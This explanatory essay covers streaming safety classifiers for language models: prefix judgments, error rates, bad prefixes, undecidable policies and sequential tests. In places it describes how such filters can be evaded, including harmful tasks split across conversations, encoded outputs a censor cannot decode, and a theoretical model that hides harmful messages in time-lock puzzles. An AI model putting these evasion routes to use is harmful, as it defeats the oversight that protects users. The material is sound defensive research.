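# Judging Harm from Incomplete Text: What Classifiers Can and Cannot Tell from a Prefix

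## What does it mean to judge a text before it is finished?

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually also run a safety classifier, a program that estimates whether a text breaks the company's rules on, say, weapons, self-harm or harassment. Developers built the first of these classifiers for complete texts, such as comments or forum posts. But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chat products stream the answer, showing the user each token as it arrives. A classifier meant to stop a harmful answer midway can therefore judge only the prefix, the text written so far.

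An operator can avoid the problem by making the user wait. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its guardrail software, describes two options. In one, every check finishes before any text appears. In the other, text appears at once while the checks run, so violating content may be visible briefly before a check triggers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice. By default, Amazon's cloud service holds back each chunk of the answer until the filter has scanned it, but a faster mode sends chunks immediately and blocks only what follows a detected violation. NVIDIA's toolkit has the opposite default, according to *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, and sends text to the user before checking it. Microsoft added this option to its OpenAI service in 2023, but only for customers it had approved.

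Anthropic checks answers while streaming them. Its *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers can stop an answer partway, leaving a fragment and a machine-readable note that it stopped because of a refusal. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial completions may be harder to evaluate. If developers request moderation scores with a streamed answer, the scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated, when the user may have already read all of it.

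### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer is 600 tokens long. Without streaming, the user waits 12 seconds for the complete answer, plus the time for the check. With streaming, the first words appear almost at once, and after three seconds the prefix is 150 tokens long, a quarter of the answer. A full-text classifier scores the answer once, at token 600, while a streaming classifier scores the prefix repeatedly as it grows, perhaps at every token or every sentence.

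The score is typically a number between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the classifier flags the text. The classifier flags a text that scores 0.62 if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses, as Google notes in its teaching material on classification.

Four measures appear in nearly every study of these systems. The example in the table assumes 1,000 answers, 20 of them harmful. The classifier flags 16 of the harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

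| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | harmful answers flagged ÷ all harmful answers | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | harmless answers flagged ÷ all harmless answers | 49 ÷ 980 = 5% |
| Precision | harmful answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged | 16 ÷ 65 ≈ 25% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | ≈ 0.38 |

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. It also depends heavily on how common harm is in the test set. If the same classifier, still with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers, its precision rises to 94% and its F1 to 0.86.

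Live traffic looks much more like the first case than the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content. They flagged 0.05% of exchanges on production traffic, where an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. Both numbers count every flag, correct or not, so they are not false-positive rates, but they give an idea of the scale an operator has to consider. A false-positive rate of 5%, respectable on many benchmarks, would interrupt one harmless conversation in twenty.

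### Already harmful, probably harmful, harmful in the end

"Is this text harmful?" can mean three things when the text is unfinished. Suppose a policy forbids insults, and a model has so far written "Martin is a complete and utter". The first question is whether the prefix is already harmful, and it isn't, because it contains no insult. The second is how likely the prefix is to lead to harm. If eight out of ten plausible continuations are insults such as "fool" or "idiot", a reasonable estimate is 0.8. The third is whether the finished text is harmful, and it isn't if the model completes the sentence with "gentleman".

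If the next word had been "fool", the judgment of the finished text would have been the opposite, but the other two answers would have stayed the same because they depend only on the six words already written. The 0.8 was not a mistake in either case, because a well-calibrated forecast can still favor the wrong outcome for a particular sentence.

Researchers have built classifiers around each reading. Boundary detection means training a classifier to recognise whether the prefix has already crossed the line; the first point at which it has is the onset. Forecasting means training it to estimate where the prefix is heading. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define the forecast as an expected value. Write x for the user's request, y₁…y_t for the answer up to token t, and O for a judge that gives a completed answer a harm score between 0 and 1. Then

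V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[ O(x, y₁…y_t followed by a continuation) ],

where the average runs over plausible continuations. "Plausible" hides a choice, because the value depends on which model supplies the continuations. A model that tends to refuse will make the same prefix look safer than a model that does not. At the last token nothing remains to average over, and the forecast becomes the judge's verdict on the finished text.

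An operator who acts on forecasts will sometimes cut off a harmless sentence, such as the one calling Martin a gentleman. Waiting for the boundary lets that sentence finish, but the operator can then act only after an insult has been written. If the text goes straight to the screen, the user will already have read the insult.

Knowing that a finished answer is harmful also doesn't reliably tell us which of its parts are. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, assembled 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers and had a language model label the answers sentence by sentence. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, only 46% of the sentences were harmful. The harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers, so there is no fixed position at which to look for them. The word labels are rough, since the researchers marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful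 sentence as harmful, but they still show that much of a harmful answer is ordinary text.

### A lopsided decision

Each time a streaming classifier checks an answer, the system can either stop the answer or let it continue. Stopping is final, at least for that answer. Letting it continue leaves the option of stopping it later, but shows the user more of it.

Once a reader has seen text, deleting it cannot make them unsee it. A case of political censorship illustrates this, although the content was not harmful in the sense that concerns safety classifiers. Li (2025) reported in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered a question in English about the camps in Xinjiang with 677 words, then deleted the answer two seconds later and suggested talking about something else. The article quotes from the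 deleted answer and ends by advising readers to save their answers fast.

Stopping an answer creates the opposite problem, because nobody learns how it would have ended. Another investigation of Chinese chatbots, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, describes a request to DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but as the letters "Liu" began to show, the entire text vanished, including those names. The investigators attribute the deletion to the mention of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Peace Prize. They are very likely right, but the name never appeared in full, so this remains an inference.

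Stopping answers early makes a classifier's errors harder to measure. A harmful answer that was wrongly released can be found and examined, but when the system wrongly stops a harmless one, the text that would have proved the error is never written. An operator who looks only at stopped answers therefore cannot reliably count the false alarms among them. Forecasts are even harder to check, because stopping an answer removes the outcome that was predicted. Researchers avoid this problem by studying answers that run to the end. Kavumba and colleagues replay recorded answers to the classifier token by token. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic but cannot block it.

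Wrong stops also cause practical problems. Anthropic tells developers that after one of its streaming classifiers triggers a refusal, the refusals will continue until they remove or rephrase the turn that caused it, or clear the conversation.

### Three ways to lack text

An unwritten future is only one reason why a check may have too little to go on.

Text that has already been written can also lie outside the window, the stretch that a check can read at one time. By default, NVIDIA's toolkit checks an answer in chunks of 200 tokens and carries 50 tokens over from one chunk to the next, so the second check reads tokens 151 to 400. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the fifth and last check reads only tokens 751 to 1,000, even though the answer is complete by then. A check that reads the answer without the user's request also has a window problem, because a short reply such as "yes, both together"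 can be innocent or alarming depending on the question. An exchange classifier avoids this second problem by scoring the answer so far together with the request that prompted it.

The missing pieces may also be in other conversations. Someone can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition, and send each request in a new chat or from a different account. A classifier that reads one of these conversations in full still reads only part of the task, however large its context window.

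These kinds of missing text need largely different remedies. Waiting provides the text that has yet to be written, but it doesn't help when the window is too short to hold what came before. A longer window, or a summary of what has dropped out of it, recovers the earlier part of a single conversation. Combining pieces from separate conversations requires the operator to link those conversations, which raises questions of identity and privacy that a better classifier cannot settle.

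### Full-text classifiers on partial answers

The first moderation tools for language models grew out of moderating human writing, where a post is complete before anyone checks it. Li and colleagues count Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard among the tools designed to check complete text. When chat products began to stream answers, developers ran their existing classifiers on whatever text had arrived, treating each unfinished answer as if it were complete.

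Guardrails AI's *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures* (2024) describes how the company's software checked answers as they were generated. As chunks A, B and C arrived, it checked A, then AB, then ABC. This preserved context, but an answer of ten equal chunks meant processing 55 chunks' worth of text instead of ten. The company then allowed a different amount of context for each check, such as one sentence for personal data and more for politeness, where sarcasm can mislead. This reduced computation but gave the checks less context. Classifiers designed for streaming came later. In October 2025, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces one of them, still described the mainstream open-source models as judging only finished responses.

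A classifier reused in this way learned from complete texts but has to judge incomplete ones. Li and colleagues measured how much this mismatch matters by training several models on complete answers, then running them on growing prefixes. They counted an answer as harmful once the model had flagged a set number of tokens, choosing the number between one and ten that worked best on separate validation data. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and for harmless answers) fell from 92.8 to 78.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. ModernBERT, a much smaller model, lost only about three points. Qwen's lower score came from false alarms. Its recall on harmful answers rose from 92.3% to 98.4%, but its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers it flagged as harmful, rose from about 7% to about 37%. Reused classifiers may still tend to stop harmful answers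 late, as Li and colleagues had argued.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SentGuard* with a stricter measure, the streaming false-positive rate, which is the share of safe answers that a classifier flags at any prefix. On their StreamSafe test set, the full-text classifier WildGuard-7B reached an F1 of 95.4 on whole answers, but when run sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. If half the test set were harmful, an F1 of 95.4 would cap the false-positive rate on whole answers at about 10%. The increase depends on the material, however. StreamSafe includes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. On XSTest, an older set of answers without that reasoning, WildGuard's streaming false-positive rate was under 6%.

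Part of the gap arises because a streaming classifier can raise a false alarm at every check, while a full-text classifier checks only once. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prefixes, and the checks were independent, 50 checks would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of harmless answers. Successive prefixes overlap almost entirely, so the errors are far from independent and the true figure would be lower, though still at least 1%.

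The rest of the difficulty comes from gaps in the training data. A classifier trained only on complete texts has seen no examples of sentences that break off before a word that changes their meaning, such as "not". The labels offer little help, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, theirs describe whole exchanges, while streaming requires predictions throughout. Cutting the training texts into prefixes and giving each one the label of its full text would supply the missing examples, but it would also mislabel harmless openings. Kavumba and colleagues observe that every unsafe answer beginning with "I" or "The" would then train the classifier to treat that word as unsafe.

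## When can harm be recognised from a prefix in principle?

Sometimes a few words are enough to show that a text is harmful. If a policy forbids a particular slur, an answer that contains the slur breaks the policy however it continues. Computer scientists call such a beginning a bad prefix, a finite sequence that no continuation can make acceptable. The idea comes from research on monitoring computer programs, where a monitor detects only the steps a program has taken so far and has to intervene before the program does something forbidden.

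### Bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that meet some requirement. A safety property, in their terms, rules out a "bad thing", such as two processes entering a protected section of code at the same time. Write σ for a run and σ₁…σᵢ for its first i states. Then P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point of no return:

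if σ is not in P, there is a step i such that σ₁…σᵢ followed by β is not in P, for every continuation β.

The beginning σ₁…σᵢ is the bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) illustrates the term with the requirement that an endless string of digits be all 0s or all 1s. Once the digit changes, no continuation can satisfy the requirement.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a program serving every request. No prefix can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

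A chatbot policy can combine the two in the same way. Suppose an answer about medicines must contain no insults and must at some point advise the reader to ask a pharmacist. An insult at token 40 already violates the policy, but if the advice is missing at that point, the model may still give it. Kupferman and Vardi (2015), in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, call a requirement counterable if it has at least one bad prefix, even if some violations never produce one. The medicines policy is counterable because a prefix containing an insult is bad. A check on prefixes can therefore catch insults partway through, but answers that lack the advice can be caught only once they are complete.

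With a length limit, a harmful omission can be recognised slightly before the answer ends. If answers may run to 600 tokens and the necessary advice takes 12, an answer that has not begun the advice by token 589 can no longer include all of it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) similarly notes that, for access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is.

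Schneider showed that if a monitor can only watch a program's steps and halt it, every policy it can enforce is a safety property. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet, and it halts the program at the first attempt to send a message afterwards.

### A banned phrase and a later correction

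A banned phrase works much like the forbidden message. A simple program can track how much of the phrase has matched as tokens arrive, and the verdict is final once the phrase's last word arrives. A program can also handle some context. For example, a rule might forbid the word "assassin" unless the next word is "bug", since an assassin bug is an insect. A prefix that ends in "assassin" does not yet break the rule, but the next word decides whether it does, so a system that delays its output by one word can enforce the rule exactly.

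In other texts, harm can only be recognised later. "NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio" breaks a policy against false claims if the answer ends there. But if the next sentence is "Conspiracy theorists have repeated this for decades, and it is wrong", the answer accurately describes a false belief, so the first sentence is not a bad prefix.

Schneider's analysis shows that a monitor that guarantees the policy in such a case must halt the program at the offending point, even though some continuations would have been acceptable, because the run might end before the redeeming step. A chatbot's answer can also end early, because the model reaches its length limit or the user closes the window. A monitor that stops the answer after the first sentence in effect enforces a stricter policy, which forbids false claims even when a correction follows. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter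 policy always enforces the looser one too, but may also forbid runs that the looser one allows, or in the extreme case all runs.

Whether harm can be recognised from a prefix depends largely on whether the operator's policy covers the finished answer or everything that appears on the user's screen. In a finished answer, a later sentence can repair an earlier one. Under a policy on what appears on screen, later text cannot undo a violation, so every violation has a bad prefix, meaning one that no continuation can make acceptable. This gives a streaming classifier a clearer task, but it also means blocking sentences in refutations, history lessons and novels that would have been fine in context.

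Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, assume that harm is permanent, meaning that every longer answer that begins with a harmful answer is also harmful. This is true by construction for the keyword lists they use in several experiments. It is also plausible for dangerous instructions, which remain usable when a warning follows, but much less plausible for quotations, irony and false claims. Nazeri and colleagues also allow a trained classifier as the judge, and a classifier that flags the sentence about the studio may not flag the text once the correction is added.

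Unless something restricts what the model can write, however, any innocent beginning can continue with a slur, so no prefix can guarantee that the rest of the answer will be harmless. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved a related asymmetry for programs that an AI assistant submits to a gatekeeper. If a rule forbids a certain operation, running the programs for long enough reveals every one that breaks it, but no procedure can verify every program that complies.

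Confidentiality is harder still to judge. Pérez-Acle considers a rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has received. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and a report that has stopped growing may be complete or just slow. No procedure can confirm every leak or every case of compliance. Reading a single report doesn't help much, since the rule compares it with the report the program would have published under the other secret.

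### The cost of a shared prefix

When a prefix leaves both outcomes open, a verdict on the finished answer is a guess, and simple arithmetic limits how good the guess can be. Take all the answers that begin with the same prefix, and let p be the share that turn out to be harmful. At that point the classifier has read exactly the same text in every case, so it cannot treat the harmful answers differently from the harmless ones. If it flags the prefix, it is wrong about the harmless share, 1 − p. If it doesn't, it is wrong about the harmful share, p. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a classifier that flags the prefix with probability q has an error rate of

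q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p,

which always lies between p and 1 − p. No verdict at that point can therefore have an error rate below min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two.

Suppose 1,000 answers share a prefix and p is 0.3, so 300 of them turn out to be harmful. Flagging the prefix interrupts 700 harmless answers, letting it pass misses the 300 harmful ones, and deciding each case by a fair coin toss produces about 500 errors. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 30%. A larger classifier or more training data would not lower it, because the text that determines whether an answer is harmful has not been written yet. A loss function designed for shared prefixes can change what a classifier learns from them, but it cannot lower this limit either.

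The limit applies only to judgments about the finished answer. In principle, a classifier can always judge correctly whether the prefix is already harmful.

More text usually lowers the best possible error rate and can never raise it, because a classifier could always ignore the extra text. Suppose the next sentence divides the 1,000 answers into two groups of 500, with no harmful answers in the first group and 60% in the second. The overall harmful share is still 30%, but the best classifier now passes the first group and flags the second, making 200 errors instead of 300. At the last token, p is either 0 or 1 and the best possible error rate is zero, though with a bad prefix p reaches 1 before the end.

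Over a whole stream of traffic, the minimum error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p) across the prefixes that occur. If p is 0.01 for 90% of them and 0.3 for the other 10%, the minimum is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3.9%. This calculation doesn't show how common ambiguous prefixes are. Short prefixes seem to be quite informative on average. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that after 30% of an answer, five classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer score on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds.

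Such averages may make classifiers look better than they are. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe answers turn harmful near the beginning, which leaves few examples with a long safe opening. The report introduces a benchmark that adds such examples, some of which stay safe while others turn harmful. A classifier that does well on ordinary test sets may have encountered few examples of either kind.

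### Who writes the rest?

Like the forecasts described earlier, p depends on which model writes the continuation. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of an opening that promises instructions for building a bomb and breaks off before the first step. To use invented figures, a model without safety training might give the instructions in 95% of cases, while a model trained to refuse might do so in 2%. The best verdict is then to flag the opening for the first model, with an error rate of 5%, and to let it pass for the second, with an error rate of 2%. A classifier that learned to flag this opening from the first model's answers would be wrong 98% of the time on the second's.

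Even changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of each token is, can alter p. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to the same prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Finding no harmful answers in a sample doesn't show that the probability of harm is zero. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search the tree of possible answers directly, giving priority to branches that look likely to turn harmful. Because they assume that harm is permanent, the search can stop at a harmful prefix and add the probability of the whole branch to its total. This total is a proven lower limit on the probability of harm. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful within a limit of 1,000 tokens. Under the same limit, the search proved a probability of at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 0.8 and at least 4 ×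 10⁻¹⁹ at 0.2. The true probabilities may be closer together than these lower limits.

At temperature zero a model always picks the most likely token, so in principle each prefix has only one continuation and p is 0 or 1. A checker with its own copy of the model could find out which, but only by generating the rest of the answer, which amounts to waiting for the end.

Intervening can change p as well. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies agents, models that act through software tools. Blocking an agent's action can change what it proposes next, so error rates measured without blocking may not hold once blocking begins. A p measured on ordinary traffic is also unreliable if a hostile user steers the continuation.

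### Policies that no program can decide

Some limits remain even when the whole text is available. A policy is decidable if some program can determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids any given text. Some precisely defined policies are not decidable.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this idea to language models. Models can write programs, and an operator may want to forbid some of them, such as malware, because of what they do. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that for any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether the program has it. A filter that judged every output correctly would have to judge every program correctly, so such a filter cannot exist.

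Pérez-Acle illustrates the difficulty with a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A gatekeeper that was right about every program would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other question that someone could build into a program this way.

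In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a more general result. They define a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and a complete output and either blocks or passes the output. The guard is exact if it blocks every output in B and passes all others. They assume the language model is "full", meaning every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and some sequence of random choices.

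Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- An exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.
- If B is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. A guard that catches everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a guard that passes everything permitted also lets through infinitely many forbidden ones.

If a program can decide B, that program can serve as the exact guard, which proves one direction of the first part. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the string w is forbidden. The guard only has to be right about outputs that the model can produce in response to the given prompt, so we first need a prompt that can lead the model to produce w. A program can find one by trying prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces w. The search must end because every string is a possible output.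 The program then gives the guard that prompt together with w and returns the guard's answer. Since this works for every w, the search and the guard together decide B. Therefore, if B is undecidable, an exact guard cannot exist.

The second part follows from a similar idea. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many strings, a programmer could in principle add a list of the exceptions and get a procedure that decides the policy. No such procedure exists for an undecidable policy, so the guard must be wrong about infinitely many strings.

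Theorem 2 is about monitors that, before each action, either allow it or stop the program. The policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. Any extension of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden, so every forbidden sequence is a bad prefix. An exact monitor stops the program when, and only when, the next action would make the sequence forbidden. Amer and colleagues proved that such a monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. If the set is undecidable, a monitor that prevents every violation also blocks infinitely many permitted sequences, and a monitor that never blocks a permitted sequence allows infinitely many forbidden ones.

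The theorems leave open which policies are decidable, and Amer and colleagues work through several cases. Policies that ban particular phrases are decidable, including rules like the one about the assassin bug. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, but it becomes decidable if the statements use only addition. Policies on what programs do are undecidable, for the reason that Glukhov and colleagues gave. A policy on what a message leads its recipient to do is also undecidable if the recipient would carry out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues point out that people are not like this, and that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

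A rule can be decidable even when violations can't be recognised from a prefix. For example, a program can easily check whether a finished text closes every bracket it opens, but without a length limit no run of opening brackets is a bad prefix, because the closing brackets could still follow. The theorems also assume a precisely defined set of forbidden texts. A rule against harassment doesn't define such a set until someone specifies which texts it forbids, so for many everyday moderation policies the question of decidability has no answer yet.

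### Harm that no efficient filter can find

Even if an exact filter exists, it may be far too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies what filters can achieve in a reasonable amount of time. Its central tool is the time-lock puzzle, which hides a message from anyone who has not carried out a long computation of a chosen length. The puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

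A language model normally makes random choices as it writes. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose choices look random but conceal a puzzle with a harmful message inside. They prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, every language model whose outputs are random enough has a malicious counterpart of this kind that runs about as fast as the original. The counterpart's answers are harmful by a certain standard, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the original's, even if it reads the prompt and the complete answer and runs for longer than the model.

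The proof shows that such a case exists, using a model and a standard of harm built for the purpose. In the formal version, solving the puzzle takes exponentially long, so an ordinary reader could not recover the hidden message. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of the standard as nature's judgment of the consequences. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise in the output. The theorem therefore does not rule out catching insults, and is more relevant to text whose effects are hard to foresee.

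The proof also depends on the security of one particular puzzle, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Newer puzzles may withstand such a computer, but Ball and colleagues leave the extension of their construction to puzzles in general for future work.

The prompt is the beginning of every exchange, and another of their theorems shows that, for some models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter lacks the time the model has to uncover the hidden request. Waiting for the answer can help, because the model in this construction responds to the hidden request as it would to an open one, and a filter on the answer may recognise the result.

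### How far do the limits reach?

Some of these limits disappear once the text is complete, and others remain.

| Limit | What the check has read | Does it remain when the text is complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without a bad prefix (Schneider) | The steps so far | No |
| Shared-prefix error, min(p, 1 − p) | The prefix | No, it falls to zero |
| Undecidable policies on outputs (Glukhov and colleagues; Amer and colleagues, Theorem 1) | The complete output | Yes |
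| Undecidable policies on actions (Amer and colleagues, Theorem 2) | The actions so far and the next one | Yes |
| Concealed harm (Ball and colleagues) | The prompt and the complete answer | Yes |

A limit on judging complete answers also applies to judging their prefixes, since a classifier that has the whole text could always ignore the ending. A streaming classifier therefore faces every limit that a full-text classifier does, plus others that come from not seeing the ending.

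Theorem 1 sets no minimum on average error, because it counts strings without considering how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show this with a construction. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists even if the policy is undecidable, though nobody has a general method for building one. The shared-prefix limit does set a minimum on average error. With p at 0.3, almost a third of verdicts at that point will be wrong in ordinary use, however simple the policy.

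A low average error is less reassuring when someone is looking for inputs on which the guard fails. Suppose one use in 1,000 is hostile, one hostile attempt in five succeeds, and each success costs at least $1 million. By Amer and colleagues' formula, the expected loss is then at least $200 per use, however rarely the guard fails on ordinary traffic. In simulations, Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, as well as programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

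The assumption that every finite string is a possible output also matters, because real systems cap the length of their answers, which makes the set of possible outputs finite. Any fixed policy on a finite set is decidable, because a program could look up each verdict in a complete table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 600 tokens, though, the table would need about 10³⁰⁰⁰ entries. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take any given length limit and produce a program that decides the policy for outputs within that limit. They add that a particular capped system may still have an exact guard that takes little compute. Pérez-Acle similarly finds that a time limit on programs makes every rule decidable, but that a checker that is always right must use almost all of the allotted time on some programs.

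Glukhov and colleagues recognised that their undecidability argument does not strictly apply to computers with finite memory and bounded outputs, and offered a second argument that does. They supposed that the recipient may have a private method of turning harmless-looking text into forbidden text, and that the model can write text for that method to decode. If the censor doesn't know the method, any output might stand for any other, so the censor must permit everything or nothing. This doesn't contradict the finite table of verdicts, because the table is built for a fixed list of forbidden strings, while here the list depends on what the recipient can decode. The argument is also only as strong as its premise that the private method could be anything. Glukhov and colleagues also discussed harm assembled from permitted pieces, which a table of verdicts on single answers could not detect.

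Exact enforcement is more realistic for actions. Suppose an agent must never delete a customer database. By Rice's theorem, no guard can always determine from a program's text whether it will attempt the deletion. A monitor can instead let the program run and refuse the deletion when it is requested. According to Amer and colleagues, this prevents every violation without stopping any permitted run. For this kind of policy, monitoring each step works better than analysing all the code in advance.

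The guarantee holds only if somebody lists the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. He also noted that a monitor cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, because it cannot stop the clock. Similarly, a check that runs after the text has reached the user's screen cannot stop the text from being shown. Ray adds that a gate can exactly enforce a safety policy only if what it can remember is enough to recognise the acceptable prefixes.

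Chat answers benefit less, because the harm often lies in delivering the text. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy on texts is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly on their delivery, since it would have to decide whether each text is forbidden before delivering it. If the text is a program and the harm comes from something the program does later, a monitor can still wait and block that action.

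## What do early-exit classification and incremental parsing show?

Only more text can reduce the error that a shared prefix causes, so an operator wants to know how much text is enough. Statisticians answered a version of that question for factory inspectors in the 1940s. More recent work has measured how soon a program can detect depression from someone's posts, and how often a parser changes its analysis of a sentence as the words arrive.

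### Fewer layers or fewer words

"Stopping early" has two meanings in this literature. A program can stop reading before the end of the text, or it can read everything and stop computing before the last layer of its network. A neural network processes its input in layers, each working on the output of the one before. The standard version of BERT, a widely used network for analysing text, has 12 layers. An early-exit network adds small classifiers partway through, so that easy inputs can skip the remaining layers.

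*BranchyNet* (2017) describes an early design in which each side branch of the network assigns a probability to every possible label. If the entropy of these probabilities is low, meaning that one label has most of the probability, the network returns that label and stops. Networks built this way ran two to six times faster. DeeBERT (2020) applied the entropy rule to BERT, with an exit after each layer. Patience-based exit, also from 2020, stops when several consecutive layers have produced the same label, which protects against a single exit that is confident and wrong.

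A 12-layer classifier might read the prefix "Martin is a complete and utter" and exit at layer 4. Its confidence there is in effect a prediction of what layer 12 would output, and running the other eight layers on the same input would check that prediction. But no number of layers can reveal whether the next word is "fool" or "gentleman", so the shared-prefix limit is the same at layer 12 as at layer 4. Agreement between layers can't reveal the next word either, because all the layers work from the same six words. Even if most inputs exit after a third of the layers, it doesn't follow that a classifier can judge most answers after a third of their tokens.

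Early exits can still be useful in a streaming classifier because they reduce the computation needed to check the text that has arrived, which allows more frequent checks. They don't reduce the uncertainty about the text still to come.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for inspecting manufactured goods. The inspector examines items one at a time and after each one accepts the batch, rejects it or examines another. Applied to text, the test compares two hypotheses, that the text is harmful and that it is harmless. For each sentence it asks how much more likely that sentence is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and it multiplies the answers:

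Λₙ = [P(s₁ | harmful) ÷ P(s₁ | harmless)] × … × [P(sₙ | harmful) ÷ P(sₙ | harmless)].

Let a be the false-positive rate the operator will accept and b the share of harmful texts the operator is willing to miss. The rule is then:

- flag the text once Λₙ reaches about (1 − b)/a;
- clear it once Λₙ falls to about b/(1 − a);
- otherwise read another sentence.

The test flags only texts that are at least A times as likely under "harmful" as under "harmless", where A is the upper threshold. It must therefore flag harmful texts at least A times as often as harmless ones. The first rate is 1 − b and the second is a, so A is at most (1 − b)/a. The same argument gives the lower threshold. Both thresholds are approximate because the last sentence read usually takes the product somewhat past them.

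Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, measured in nats. A sentence that contributes 0.5 nats is about 1.65 times as likely in a harmful text as in a harmless one, which is fairly weak evidence. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.05, the upper threshold is 950, or 6.86 nats, and the lower is about 0.05, or −3.0 nats. Harmful texts finish at the upper threshold 95% of the time and at the lower one 5%, so their average total is 0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 3.0, or about 6.4 nats. At 0.5 nats a sentence, reaching that total takes about 13 sentences. If each sentence is 20 tokens, that is 260 tokens, more than two-fifths of a 600-token answer.

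Raising the false-alarm rate a by a factor of ten, to 0.01, shortens the average wait only from about 13 sentences to about 8, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Stronger evidence per sentence helps more. At 2 nats a sentence, three or four sentences are enough to achieve the original error rates.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that one hypothesis is true from start to finish. Ordinary text satisfies neither assumption. A second sentence about the same chemical adds less information than the first, so multiplying the ratios counts some of the evidence twice. An answer can also begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. If each harmless sentence contributes 0.5 nats toward the harmless hypothesis, the test clears the text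 after about six of them and stops, missing any harm that follows. Methods for detecting a change, such as the cumulative sum that E. S. Page published in 1954, avoid this by never letting the running total fall below zero, so a long harmless opening cannot offset later evidence of harm.

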